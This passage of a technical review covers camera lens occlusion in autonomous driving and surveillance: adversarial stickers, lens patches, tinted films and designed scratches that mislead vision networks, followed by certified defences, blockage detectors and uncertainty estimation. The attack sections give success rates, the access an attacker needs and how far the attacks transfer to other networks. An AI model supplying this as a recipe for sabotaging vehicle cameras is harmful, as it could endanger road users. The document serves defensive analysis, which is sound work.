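Li and colleagues also measured how much physical limits weaken the attack. With realistic dots, simulated attacks on street signs produced the attacker's chosen label 33% of the time, averaged over 50 target classes. When the dots could take any colour, size and opacity, one attack reached 83%, but its dots were impossible to print and too opaque to go unnoticed.

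#### Hiding one kind of object

In *The Translucent Patch* (2021), Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues extended the idea to object detection. They wanted a detector to miss stop signs but still find everything else, so their version of R also penalised changes to the other classes. They designed the patch with full access to the detector YOLOv5, then put the patch on a webcam and filmed driving videos on a computer screen. They also tested two plain coloured films and a patch with random shapes.

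| On the lens | Stop signs missed | Other objects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Designed patch | 42% | 22% |
| Random patch | 21% | 19% |
| Plain coloured films | 93–99% | 82–83% |

The random patch alone accounts for about half of the missed stop signs. Designing the patch raised the miss rate by 22 percentage points for stop signs and only 2 for other objects, so the attacker mainly gained selectivity. Plain film makes the detector miss far more stop signs, but it also makes the car miss four fifths of everything around it, which is an obvious fault. A car that misses mostly stop signs may keep driving.

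The attack also worked on detectors that the designers hadn't used. In simulation, average precision for stop signs fell from 95% to 53% on YOLOv5, from 94% to 55% on Faster R-CNN and from 82% to 57% on YOLOv2.

Zolfi and colleagues also put plain coloured films on the front camera of a Tesla Model X. One film hid a stop sign from the driver-assistance system, and another made the car's display show a red traffic light as green. They gave no success rate, but this is the only one of these lens tests on a commercial driving system, and the films needed no optimisation or copy of the network. An attacker doesn't always need skill to cause a specific and dangerous error, because a film that changes every colour in the image will affect any task that depends on colour.

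Stickers are fairly easy to find on inspection and hard to pass off as innocent. Some later designs address this. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) describes translucent stickers with patterns that resemble raindrops.

### A scratch that acts only in bright light

The scratched-lens attack that He and colleagues published in June 2026 is better disguised, because a scratch looks like ordinary wear and barely affects the picture until a compact bright light, such as a headlight or the sun's reflection off a car, hits it. The resulting streak appears near the vehicle the light came from, which is often the object whose distance matters most.

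The attack targeted networks that estimate distance from a single image. The attacker needs brief access to the lens or its cover, approximate camera specifications and a similar network to practise on. The attacker needs only the practice network's outputs, not its weights. The search used 100 trials per image sequence.

In simulated tests on night-time nuScenes images, the designed scratches changed the estimated distance of a vehicle by these percentages of its true distance:

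| Distance network | Random scratches, average | Designed to bring the vehicle closer | Designed to push it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonoDepth2 | −8% | −29% | +9% |
| md4all | −3% | −32% | +23% |
| DCPI-Depth | +6% | −9% | +36% |

For a vehicle 20 metres away, a shift of −32% brings the estimate 6.4 metres closer.

The random column probably makes accidental scratches look too harmless. It averages shifts in both directions, so one scratch that made a vehicle appear 20% closer and another that made it appear 20% farther away would average to zero. The comparison shows that designing the mark controls the direction of the error, but it doesn't show how often an accidental scratch causes a large error.

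A scratch also has to work on traffic its designer has never seen. On new scenes and vehicles at similar distances and angles, the designed scratches kept 24% to 92% of their effect, depending on the network, the lighting and the intended direction.

For the physical test, He and colleagues mounted two cameras together, one behind a clean cover and one behind a scratched cover, and drove an SUV towards them. The scratched cover changed the distance estimates most at around 20 metres, where in the strongest case the estimate rose to about 26 metres. At night with the SUV's lights off, the same cover changed the estimates by an average of only 0.1% for one network and 1.6% for the other.

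The controls in this test were clean covers and unlit headlights, so it did not compare designed scratches with random ones. The best physical evidence that the design matters comes from OVM3D, a network that draws 3D boxes around vehicles. By day, scratches designed to make the SUV appear closer or farther away had the intended effect. At night, with headlights shining almost straight into the camera, the scratch hid the SUV instead of changing its apparent distance. OVM3D missed the SUV in every frame from the scratched camera, compared with 6% of frames from the clean one.

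Using the wrong practice network has a similar result. In simulation, He and colleagues tested scratches designed for distance networks on 3D detectors. The detectors missed 13% to 52% of the vehicles, but the detected positions of the rest barely changed. An attacker who guesses the wrong network can't control the type of error, but may still cause a serious one.

A second camera doesn't necessarily help. A stereo camera calculates distance by comparing two views, and a scratched cover over one lens made a surface 21 metres away appear to be about 2 metres away. Software that removes lens flare reduced md4all's night-time shift only from 23.0% to between 19.6% and 21.5%. Training md4all on scratched images didn't stop an attacker who then designed new scratches against the retrained network.

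The attack fails when many lights produce streaks at once and hide the designed one. He et al. have not tested it on cameras behind a windscreen, or on a car that combines its cameras with LiDAR or radar.

### Why more context can mean more exposure

None of these three attacks targeted semantic segmentation. The closest evidence is from a digital attack by Nakka and Salzmann, who tested whether changing one part of a street scene could make objects elsewhere disappear. They altered only pixels of static things such as road and buildings, and tried to make the network label cars and other moving objects as the nearest background class. They then kept the altered pixels at least a set distance from any moving object, in images 1,024 pixels wide. The table shows the share of targeted pixels that the network labeled as the attacker intended.

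| Network | No minimum distance | 50 pixels | 100 pixels | 150 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 64% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| DRN | 86% | 22% | 3% | 1% |
| DANet | 90% | 81% | 43% | 10% |
| PSPNet | 90% | 73% | 60% | 23% |
| PSANet | 90% | 71% | 65% | 47% |

(The attack stopped once it reached 90%, so the real ceiling may be higher.)

FCN uses little context, so the attack had almost no effect on it at a distance of 50 pixels. Distance protected PSANet much less because it connects every position in the image to every other. These connections help PSANet on clean images, where its mIoU was 0.72 and FCN's was 0.66, but an attacker can use any route that carries helpful context to a pixel.

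A lens mark has to work on every image without being redesigned, so another of Nakka and Salzmann's tests is more relevant. They put the same patch in the centre of 400 images they hadn't used to design it. When the patch covered 2.3% of the image, it changed 60% of PSANet's labels but only 4% of FCN's. At 9% of the image, the figures were 90% and 18%.

These numbers probably overstate what a lens mark could do, since the patches had pixel-level detail that an ordinary lens would blur away. Wide context can also help. In the benchmark of driving networks described earlier, SegFormer limited the spread of ordinary damage best but was much more vulnerable to designed noise. Yuan and colleagues try to keep the benefit and reduce the risk by limiting how much attention any one position can attract and randomly dropping some attention links. They report better resistance to several kinds of patch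 attack.

### What can be proved about the worst case

A successful attack shows that at least one harmful mark exists, but a failed attack is little evidence that none does, because a better attacker might succeed. Some researchers therefore try to prove that no mark of a given kind can change the network's output.

#### Checking every rectangle

*OccRob* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) tests small image classifiers against every position of a rectangle of a given size on a given image, and every permitted change to the pixels beneath it. It represents the occlusion as extra layers in front of the network, then uses a solver to search for either a proof that no such occlusion changes the classification or a counterexample.

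For a handwritten-digit classifier with 600 artificial neurons, the program proved 28 of 30 images safe from a 2 × 2 mark that could change each pixel by up to 5% of the brightness range. With a 5 × 5 mark and changes of up to 40%, it could prove only 8 of the 30 safe. For a traffic-sign classifier, the figures were 13 and 2 out of 21. Successful proofs took two to six minutes each on average. Large segmentation networks calculate millions of values per image, so this approach is still far from being able to handle them.

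Guo and colleagues also proved that the problem is NP-complete for networks of this type, even when the mark is a single colour, so no known method can solve every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

Goyal and Dutta (2026), in *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, found an easier case. In their binarized networks, each hidden neuron outputs only +1 or −1, depending on the sign of its input. If a rectangle of uniform colour c covers part of the image, the input to neuron k in the first layer is

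z_k = m_k·c + q_k

where m_k and q_k are fixed numbers that depend on the network, the image and the rectangle's position. As c increases, the sign of z_k can change only once, at c = −q_k/m_k. If two neurons have inputs 2c + 2 and 2c + 3, they change sign at −1 and −1.5, which divides all possible colours into three ranges. Within each range every neuron's output stays the same, so testing one colour per range is enough. With N neurons in the first layer, N + 1 tests settle the matter for each position, and the total time is polynomial.

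If every pixel in the rectangle can have its own value, the problem becomes NP-complete again. The proof uses specially constructed networks and a mark covering the whole image, so it describes the hardest cases and not necessarily typical ones. But counting the possible marks shows why a designed mark is harder to rule out than plain paint. A 5 × 5 square of one shade of grey has 576 possible whole-pixel positions on a 28 × 28 image and 256 possible brightness levels, so a computer can try all of the about 147,000 combinations. If each of the 25 pixels can vary independently, there are about 10⁶⁰ patterns at every position.

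#### A guarantee for segmentation

A certified defence changes how the system reaches its answer to make a proof possible, rather than checking an existing network. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) describes the guarantee as a lower bound on performance that holds for any patch content in any permitted location.

*Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* presents what Yatsura and colleagues believe is the first such defence for segmentation. The defence offers two levels of protection.

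- **Recovery:** The system makes five copies of the image, each showing a different set of vertical strips. It fills in the missing parts by inpainting, segments each copy and takes a majority vote at every pixel. A patch no wider than a strip can appear in at most two copies. If all five copies of the clean image agree on a pixel's label, at least three votes for that label will survive any such patch.
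- **Detection:** The system hides one vertical strip at a time, so that at least one copy hides the patch completely. That copy is the same whether or not the patch was there. The network's ordinary output stands, but any disagreement between it and the copies raises an alert at that pixel. A patch therefore can't change a certified pixel's label without causing an alert.

The results below are for the transformer BEiT-B on ADE20K, whose ordinary mIoU is 53.1.

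| Guarantee | Patch size | Pixels certified and correct | mIoU on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1% of the image | 64% | 53.1 |
| Recovery | 0.5% of the image | 46% | 24.9 |

Recovery more than halves accuracy on clean images, which is a large loss for protection against an attack that may never come. Detection does not change the labels but raises false alerts on 20% of correctly labelled pixels. Classification is easier to protect because it needs only one label per image. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025), the defence PatchCleanser guarantees the correct class for 62% of ImageNet photographs against a patch covering 2% of the image, and it classifies 84% of clean photographs correctly.

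The segmentation guarantee is also weakest for small objects. With detection, the system correctly certifies an average of 57% of the true pixels in large classes such as road and sky, but an average of 33% across all classes. Yatsura and colleagues point out that a patch can cover a small object completely, and then even a person couldn't label it.

#### Why real lens marks fall outside these proofs

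The results from OccRob and from Goyal and Dutta apply to rectangles on images given to a classifier. The segmentation defence covers any pattern that stays inside one rectangle of limited size, and some lens marks might fit within that limit. On the small camera from the first section, a speck on the cover glass blurs into a disc 200 pixels wide, and a square around it would take up 1.9% of a 2,048 × 1,024 image. Yatsura and colleagues tested patches of up to 2% of the image for recovery and 5% for detection, although recovery gets worse as the patch grows.

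These proofs don't cover a sticker with several separate dots or a film over the whole lens. A scratch can also produce streaks that change position as headlights move. No method can guarantee correct labels against every possible mark, because a mark could block all the light. A useful guarantee for lenses would need limits on how much light the mark blocks and how its effect spreads across the image, ideally based on the optics of the actual camera. None of these proofs includes a model of those effects.

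### Are designed marks a realistic threat?

For most attackers, paint is still the better choice because it is cheap and needs no knowledge of the network. The plain films in Zolfi and colleagues' test did far more total damage than the optimised patch. None of the public incidents described earlier involved a designed mark. The experiments also do not closely resemble an attack on a working robotaxi, since they used videos of single objects, a computer screen and one SUV near a parking lot.

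Designed marks are worth taking seriously because a small scratch, unlike paint, looks like wear and could stay for the life of the cover. An attacker could use one to make a particular vehicle misjudge distances at night without leaving evidence of sabotage. The attacker wouldn't need the exact network, since the patches and scratches kept some of their effect on other models.

Paint is therefore the more likely threat. Designed marks are plausible but specialised, and they matter most when the target is valuable and the attacker can reach the camera unobserved. They add danger mainly because they are selective and hard to notice. A system that passes tests with random mud could still fail when its lens carries a designed mark, and a dirt alarm may not help if the picture looks clean until a headlight appears. Inspecting the glass under a bright light, and replacing a scratched cover even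 when the daytime picture looks fine, would deal with both designed and accidental scratches.

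## Can a system tell which part of its view is blocked?

A car can wash a muddy lens, and a guard can peel tape off a surveillance camera, but only after a person or a system detects the blockage. Dedicated detectors find large, opaque blockages fairly reliably on the cameras they were developed for. They do much worse on other cameras and on thin films, and even a low false-alarm rate can produce many more false alarms than real ones.

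The simplest detectors label the whole image blocked or clear. Others label each square tile, and the most detailed ones label every pixel, which gives a rough version of the occlusion mask m.

### Comparing each frame with a clean view

A surveillance camera films the same scene all day, so software can store a record of the clear view and compare new images against it. Mantini and Shah treat this as detecting a change in a time series. This is harder outdoors, where light and weather also change the picture.

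Ma, Yan and Wu (2026), in *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions*, published a detector of this kind in July 2026. It works as follows:

1. Measure each frame's average brightness and its texture, the average difference between neighbouring pixels.
2. Average both numbers over the last 12 frames judged clear. These averages are the reference.
3. Suspect a cover if texture falls below 45% of the reference, brightness has shifted by more than 20 but at most 45 levels out of 255, and the new brightness is between 60 and 120.
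4. Compare a coarse grid of brightness values with its clean version, and cancel the alarm if the pattern looks like a lighting change.
5. Raise one alarm per episode, and never add a suspect frame to the reference.

The last step matters because updating the reference with every frame gradually makes the cover part of it. When Ma and colleagues did this, the alarm stopped while the lens was still covered. Under a separate rule, the system reports a scene change when brightness jumps by more than 80 levels.

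If the reference has a brightness of 100 and a texture of 10, a grey card over the lens that lowers them to 70 and 2 meets every condition in step 3. If black tape over a camera in a dimmer place lowers brightness from 80 to 5, the shift of 75 is too big for the cover rule and too small for the scene-change rule, so the detector raises no alarm with these settings.

Ma and colleagues tested the detector on their own simulated events and on public video. The hardest test was the University of Houston's *UHCTD*, which digitally alters footage from two outdoor cameras to simulate covered, defocused and moved views.

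| Test material | Detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 320 short clips, simulated events | 94% of covers, 49% of scene changes | 7% of clips without an event |
| 360 clips with longer covers and harder lighting | 92.5% of covers | 2.5% of clips without a cover |
| 345 ordinary recordings, 9.09 hours | Nothing to detect | None |
| UHCTD | 8 of 192 covers | 4–5% of normal frames |

The 92.5% figure is somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same clips they used for testing. Across the 103 detected events, the median detection delay was zero frames and the longest was ten.

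Nine hours without a false alarm is too short a test to show that false alarms are rare. The result is statistically compatible with up to 0.33 false alarms per camera-hour, which would be about 1,000 an hour at an airport with 3,000 cameras.

The UHCTD result is poor mainly because only 9 of the 192 covers met the detector's brightness and texture limits. The detector caught six of those nine and two of the other 183. Ma and colleagues state these limits and don't present the detector as a general one, but an attacker has no reason to choose a cover that meets them.

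A learned detector did better, but only on the camera it was trained on. Ma and colleagues retrained the last layer of an image-recognition network on one UHCTD camera. On later days from that camera, the detector found 89% of tampered frames, with false alarms on 5% of normal ones. On the other UHCTD camera, no threshold let it detect any tampered frames while keeping false alarms to 5%.

#### Eight reference pictures or 2,400

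Attarha, Shanmugi and Förster (*Poster*, February 2026) found a similar trade-off with an outdoor still camera. They collected 3,600 images over ten days, half of them normal and the rest blurred, rotated or obstructed.

One rule-based detector stores eight normal pictures taken at different times of day and in different weather. It finds distinctive points in a new picture and matches them to the stored ones. If too few match, it checks sharpness to identify blur, then checks whether brightness is nearly uniform, which suggests an obstructed lens. If enough points match, it estimates how far the camera has turned and reports a rotation only if it exceeds 50°. An alternative is a small convolutional network that labels each picture normal or abnormal.

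| | Rules | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on 1,200 test images | 90.5% | 99.75% |
| Tampered images missed, of 600 | 56 | 2 |
| False alarms on 600 normal images | 58 | 1 |
| Images needed beforehand | 8, all normal | 2,400, half of them tampered |
| Size | 8.77 KB | 37.8 MB |
| Time per image | 0.07 s | 0.02 s |

The network is clearly better if it fits on the device and the camera stays where it is. If the camera moves, its owner would need to collect a new training set for the network, including tampered pictures, whereas the rules need only a few new normal pictures. The UHCTD result suggests that skipping the new training set would be a serious mistake.

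### Looking for what stays still

As a car moves, the clear parts of its camera's view change constantly, but mud stays at the same pixels. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2008), in *Self-detection of optical contamination or occlusion in vehicle vision systems*, add up how much each pixel changes from frame to frame and group those with small totals into a static region. The software then checks whether the region has blurred edges. A mark close to the lens should have them, so this check would help to rule out the car's own bumper. *Raindrops on Windshield* (2021) describes a variant that correlates each pixel's values across pairs of frames and treats a high correlation as a sign of something static.

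Gu and colleagues use the same idea to estimate how much light gets through. They filmed for five minutes through a dirty lens and averaged the brightness and local contrast at each pixel over all 7,200 frames. Over that many frames, every part of a clean picture sees a broadly similar mix of scenes, so the averages should vary smoothly. They fitted a smooth surface to the clean areas to estimate the contrast that each dirty pixel would otherwise have had. Then

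share of light transmitted = measured average contrast / expected average contrast

If the expected contrast is 10 and the measured contrast is 6, then 60% of the light gets through and the blocked fraction, m, is 0.4. At a fully blocked pixel, the ratio of measured to expected contrast is zero, so the method can map opaque dirt too.

This method depends on movement. At a red light the whole street is static, and a driver can't wait five minutes to learn that an egg has hit the camera. One patent application on the European Patent Office register partly addresses this by choosing the time between compared frames according to the vehicle's motion. The method fails on a fixed surveillance camera because a wall in the background stays as still as the dirt on the lens.

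### Training a network to recognise dirt

A network trained to recognize dirt can detect it in a single frame, without motion or a clean reference. *SoilingNet* established this approach for cars. For that paper, researchers at the parts maker Valeo gathered 76,448 images by taking every tenth frame of short videos. Annotators drew rough polygons around the dirt and marked each one opaque or transparent. The network learned to predict those classes, either for the whole image or for tiles 64 pixels square. To save computing power, it can share its early layers with the network that detects objects and segments the road.

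At tile level, the network's recall was at least 98.9% on all four of the car's cameras, but its precision was only 59% to 71%. The network's false alarms often came from misclassifying motion blur as transparent soiling.

The network was also less accurate on new viewpoints. When it was trained on the front and rear cameras, its whole-image accuracy was 98.8% on those cameras but 84.0% when the test added the side cameras. *A Feature-based Approach for the Recognition of Image Quality Degradation* (Bauer, 2023) reached 91.8% in the same kind of test using a simple classifier and 20 statistics per image, such as the mean and variance of local contrast. With all four cameras in the training data, the network was slightly more accurate, at 99.9% compared with 98.7%.

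#### Measuring coverage

Classifying tiles takes less computation than producing a full pixel map, but one label per tile can mislead. *TiledSoilingNet* (Das, Křížek and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a tile that scores 47% clean, 5% transparent, 13% semi-transparent and 35% opaque. A detector that picks only the highest-scoring class would label this tile clean, and it would go unwashed even though more than half of it is soiled.

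Their alternative is coverage. For each tile and class,

coverage = pixels of that class in the tile / all pixels in the tile

and the four coverages add up to 1. The network predicts these fractions directly, with a typical error of about 0.1 per class, and its output stage runs about ten times as fast as one that labels every pixel.

Das and colleagues also scored the network on each tile's main class. If we merge the three soiled classes in their results, the network labelled fewer than 1% of soiled tiles as clean, but 9% of clean tiles as soiled. It often mistook clouds and sun glare for opaque dirt. It was much worse at classifying how thick the dirt was, which matters for restoration, and labelled only 58% of transparent tiles correctly.

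### Problems in the training data

Valeo released 5,000 of its soiling images as part of the WoodScape dataset, and many later studies depend on them. Beránek, Diviš and Gruber inspected the images by hand for *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2025) and found two serious problems.

One problem is leakage between the training and test sets. The images come in runs of seven or eight consecutive frames from the same scene, and the official split puts frames from a single run into both sets. A network can therefore score well by recognising a splash from the training set. Beránek and colleagues made a new split that keeps each run within one set, with 4,503 training images and 497 test images.

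The other is bad labels. They found 685 images with plainly wrong annotations, such as outlines cut off partway, and 519 with ambiguous ones. Annotators had labeled about 1,375 more inconsistently, for example by calling the same scene transparent in one frame and semi-transparent in another. If these groups don't overlap, they make up about half the public dataset. The bad labels may affect more than detectors, since several tests described earlier used WoodScape masks to simulate dirt.

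Removing the clearly wrong and ambiguous images from the training set made little difference to accuracy. Removing the inconsistent ones as well lowered accuracy for most networks, which Beránek and colleagues attribute to the smaller training set. But they kept the original labels in the test set, where a correct answer could be counted as an error, so the results don't show how much clean labels help.

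They also compared nine networks that label every pixel. The best reached 94.0% accuracy, against 87.4% for *TiledSoilingNet*, and they conclude that segmentation is superior. They acknowledge that the two results come from different data. A bigger problem is that they describe *TiledSoilingNet*'s tiles as 4 × 4 pixels, whereas Das and colleagues appear to mean a 4 × 4 grid of large tiles. The *TiledSoilingNet* test covers about 187,000 tiles, which at 4 × 4 pixels would fill only three images of the size *SoilingNet* used. Labelling a large mixed tile is a different task from labelling a pixel, so the 6.6-point gap is weak evidence of which method is better.

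### When almost every alarm is false

A detector's usefulness depends heavily on how rare blockages are. Suppose a camera takes one frame per second and is blocked in one frame out of 10,000. The detector catches 95% of blocked frames and gives a false alarm on 1% of clear ones. In a million frames, or about 12 days:

| | Frames | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 100 | 95 |
| Clear | 999,900 | 9,999 |

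Only 95 of 10,094 alarms are real. A guard who gets 860 false alarms a day will soon stop checking them.

In the outdoor-camera tests, the share of alarms that were real also depended on how common tampering was. Half of Attarha and colleagues' test images showed tampering, so about 90% of the rule-based alarms were real. If tampering affected one image in 1,000, fewer than 1% of those alarms would be real. The network's share of real alarms would fall from 99.8% to about 37%, although that estimate is based on a single false alarm.

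Waiting for several alarms in a row can greatly reduce false alarms. If errors in successive frames were independent, the probability of three consecutive false alarms would be 0.01³, or one in a million. The 9,999 false alarms would fall to about one, and a real blockage lasting 100 seconds would still trigger the alarm within a few seconds.

Real errors tend to persist, however, because a cloud or low sun stays in view. If each false alarm has a 90% chance of continuing into the next frame, the 9,999 false alarms form about 1,000 episodes averaging ten frames each, and 81% of those episodes last at least three frames. Reporting each episode once removes 90% of the messages, but the three-frame rule removes only 19% of the rest. When Ma and colleagues required two or three consecutive frames for a scene-change alarm, their overall false-alarm rate was still 6.9%.

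The system has to wait longer than the nuisance lasts before it reports a blockage. In this example, only about six of the 1,000 episodes would reach 50 frames. The rule should then accept, for example, 45 alarms out of 50, because a detector that is right 95% of the time will rarely fire on all 50 frames, even when the view is blocked. A 50-second delay is fine for dust but long for a burglary, and a battery camera that takes one picture a minute would need 50 minutes. A moving car can do better by checking whether the suspected dirt stays at the same pixels as the car turns, since mud will but a cloud usually won't.

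### What to do with a mask

The simplest response is to clean the lens. *SoilingNet* describes a system that sprays warm water, in some versions followed by air. A false alarm wastes only some water, though enough of them will empty the tank. A mark that remains after several washes is probably paint or damage such as a crack, and the car can then request a repair.

Software can also discard the labels for the area behind the mud or lower their confidence. This keeps the vehicle from relying on guesses about that area, but it doesn't correct the errors the mud has caused in the visible parts of the image. Giving the network the mask could help reduce those errors. In the earlier attention example, lowering the covered positions' score from 3 to −5 raised the weight on the visible part of the car from 30% to 74%.

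A third option is to rely on another sensor, if the same splash hasn't hit it and the network can work without the blocked camera. If none of these options is enough, the car has to slow down, hand over to a driver or stop.

Aher (2026), in *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis*, proposes a way to choose among these responses. From one image, a network estimates the severity s, from 0 to 1, of 12 kinds of degradation, and combines them into a health score:

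H = (1 − s₁)^w₁ × (1 − s₂)^w₂ × … × (1 − s₁₂)^w₁₂

Lens occlusion has the largest exponent, 1.84, so a severity of 0.3 alone lowers H to 0.52. Vignetting (darkened corners) has an exponent of 0.77, so the same severity lowers H only to 0.76. When H is between 0.6 and 0.9, the car might keep a longer following distance or check its other sensors. Below 0.6, it might alert the driver, hand over control or carry out a minimal-risk manoeuvre such as stopping.

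Aher chose the exponents and cut-offs by judgement. The network produces a map as well as a score because a single score omits location, and a small blotch over a pedestrian matters more than a large one over the sky. Aher trained the network on synthetic damage, and *REVIVE*'s detector, which reached 97% accuracy, learned from synthetic blockages, so neither result shows how often real mud would trigger the right response.

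The threshold should depend on the response. A needless wash is harmless, but a needless stop on a motorway can cause a crash.

A warning that a camera's view is blocked may be useless if it comes too late. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, is investigating Tesla's driver-assistance system, which includes software to detect degraded camera views. NHTSA (2026) found that, in the crashes it reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired visibility, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. NHTSA reports that, by Tesla's own analysis, an updated detector might have affected three of nine incidents. These cases involved conditions such as glare rather than blocked lenses, but a driver whose car has mud on its camera also needs a warning early enough to act on.

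## Do uncertainty-aware methods recover the lost accuracy?

Uncertainty-aware methods have recovered only a little of the lost accuracy in tests so far. They estimate how far to trust each label a segmentation network produces and, unlike dedicated blockage detectors, don't need pictures of mud to learn from. Most average several predictions, which can also correct some labels. In tests on damaged images, averaging has usually changed mIoU by less than three points, sometimes for the worse. The methods help more with finding wrong labels and with combining several sensors when one fails.

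### How the algorithms work

An ordinary segmentation network gives each pixel a probability for each class and labels the pixel with the most probable one. These probabilities are unreliable on unfamiliar images, where a network can give "road" a probability of 0.99 and still be wrong.

Monte Carlo dropout borrows a training technique. While a network learns, dropout switches off a random share of its units at each step, so that the network doesn't come to depend on any one of them. Engineers normally turn dropout off after training. In Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on and run the same image through the network T times. Each pass uses a different random subset of units and gives a slightly different list of probabilities, p₁ to p_T. The average

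p̄ = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_T) / T

determines the label, and the spread around it measures uncertainty. *Bayesian SegNet* (2015) was an early use of this method in semantic segmentation. It improved accuracy more on small datasets, where the network had less to learn from.

A deep ensemble averages in the same way, but over several networks trained separately from different random starting weights. Both methods multiply the computing time. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty for Semantic Segmentation* (2021), an ordinary network took about 275 milliseconds per image, an ensemble of three took 876, and five dropout passes took 1,577.

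An evidential network needs only one pass. In the version that Landgraf, Hinz and Ulrich, in *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation*, describe, the network outputs an amount of evidence e_c, zero or more, for each of C classes. Then

S = Σ(e_c + 1),  p_c = (e_c + 1) / S,  u = C / S

where p_c is the probability of class c and u is the overall uncertainty. With four classes, 14 units of evidence for road, 2 for sidewalk and none for the others, S is 20, road has a probability of 0.75 and u is 0.2. With no evidence at all, S is 4, every class has a probability of 0.25 and u is 1. That would be the ideal output behind opaque mud, but nothing in the formula prevents the network from treating mud as evidence for road.

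### Two kinds of doubt

A standard measure of uncertainty is entropy, H(p) = −Σ p_c ln p_c, in units called nats. It is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. With several passes or networks, the entropy of the average prediction splits into two parts:

H(p̄) = average of H(p_t) + mutual information

The average entropy measures how unsure the individual predictions are, which is usually taken as aleatoric uncertainty (information absent from the input). The mutual information measures how much the predictions disagree, which is usually taken as epistemic uncertainty (something the model hasn't learned). Here are three cases with two passes and two classes, road and car:

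| Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Total entropy | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| (0.95, 0.05) | (0.95, 0.05) | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0 |

The average prediction is (0.5, 0.5) in both the top and middle rows, so their total uncertainty is the same. In the top row, both passes give each class a probability near 0.5, while in the middle row, each pass gives a fairly high probability to a different class.

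Where opaque paint blocks the view, even a perfectly trained network should be uncertain, as in the top row. A network that was never trained on images with paint may also make erratic predictions, as in the middle row. Total entropy rises in both cases, so it is the safer measure. Rey, Mnih and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty evaluation of segmentation models for Earth observation*, didn't try to separate the two kinds of uncertainty because earlier work had found this difficult in practice.

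The bottom row is the dangerous case because the method reports little uncertainty about a label that may well be wrong. This happens when all the passes or networks label the paint as road. They can agree because every pass receives the same paint, and the networks in an ensemble have usually been trained on the same clean street images.

Eye scans offer a hint of which case is more common. *Uncertainty-aware retinal layer segmentation in OCT through probabilistic signed distance functions* (2024) reports that the uncertainty from dropout and ensembles reacted strongly to shadows and blinking, but hardly at all to other kinds of noise. This is mildly encouraging because shadows and blinks block part of the signal, much as mud does. But retinas look similar from scan to scan, so a gap is probably easier to detect there than in a street scene.

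### The limit on hidden pixels

Let v be everything the system receives, including the visible part of the image. Suppose that in 70% of the scenes that would produce v, a particular hidden pixel is road, and in the other 30% it is sidewalk. A network that always answers "road" is right 70% of the time. One that picks road at random 70% of the time does worse, with 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%. In general,

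best possible accuracy = the largest P(c | v) over all classes c

Dropout, ensembles and evidential networks all calculate their answers from v alone, so none of them can label such pixels correctly more than 70% of the time. An earlier frame or a laser scan adds information to v and can raise that limit.

Averaging several networks' estimates can bring accuracy closer to this limit. Suppose five networks estimate the probability of road at 0.45, 0.75, 0.65, 0.80 and 0.60. The network at 0.45 would predict sidewalk and be right 30% of the time, while the average of 0.65 gives the better prediction, road.

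The limit is much higher for pixels in clear view, so averaging could in principle recover more there. If three networks are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. But networks trained on the same streets learn to rely on similar cues. If all three use parked cars to tell road from sidewalk, they make errors on the same pixels when mud hides the cars, and the vote stays at 80%. Combining networks of different designs should help more, as in the mixture of a convolutional network and SegFormer described earlier.

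### Leaving pixels unlabelled

A system that can't label a pixel reliably can leave it blank. Suppose mud hides 15% of an image, and the network labels 95% of visible pixels and 60% of hidden ones correctly. Its overall accuracy is

0.85 × 95% + 0.15 × 60% = 89.75%

If the system leaves the hidden pixels unlabelled, the labels it does give are more reliable, with an accuracy of 95%. But this corrects no errors, and the share of the whole image with a correct label falls from 89.75% to 80.75% because the system also discards its correct guesses for the hidden pixels.

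The 95% also assumes that the system knows exactly which pixels are hidden. Suppose it relies on uncertainty instead and leaves 80% of the hidden pixels and 10% of the visible ones unlabeled. If the network is wrong no more often on those visible pixels than on other visible pixels, accuracy is 93.7% on the 79.5% of pixels that still have labels. Accuracy would be higher if the network were wrong more often on the visible pixels it left unlabeled.

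Whether to leave a pixel blank depends on how much worse a wrong label is than a missing one. If a wrong label does ten times as much harm, the system should label a pixel only when the label has a more than 90% chance of being right. This rule only works if the network's confidence is calibrated, meaning that labels with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. An overconfident network might give a mud-covered pixel a 95% probability of being road when 70% would be accurate. Correcting the probability doesn't change the network's top label, so accuracy stays the same, but the system would now leave the pixel blank.

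The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). It groups pixels by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size. ECE can be low even when a network is badly overconfident about the pixels behind the mud. If the network in the example has 95% confidence everywhere, its ECE is only 5.25%, although its confidence on hidden pixels is 35 points too high.

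### Tests with part of the image damaged

Few studies, if any, have compared a dropout, ensemble or evidential segmentation network with an ordinary one while something covers part of a camera's lens, so the evidence comes from related problems.

Some of the evidence concerns objects that hide other objects. Gillsjö and Åström (2020), in *In Depth Bayesian Semantic Scene Completion*, built a Bayesian network to label 3D scenes, including hidden parts. It outperformed a standard network when the test scenes contained a category absent from training. *Amodal Segmentation through Out-of-Task and Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a Bayesian Model* (2020) lists several studies in which "Bayesian" models handled partly hidden objects better than ordinary networks. But those models are generative, meaning they represent what whole objects look like, so their success is weak evidence about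 dropout or ensembles.

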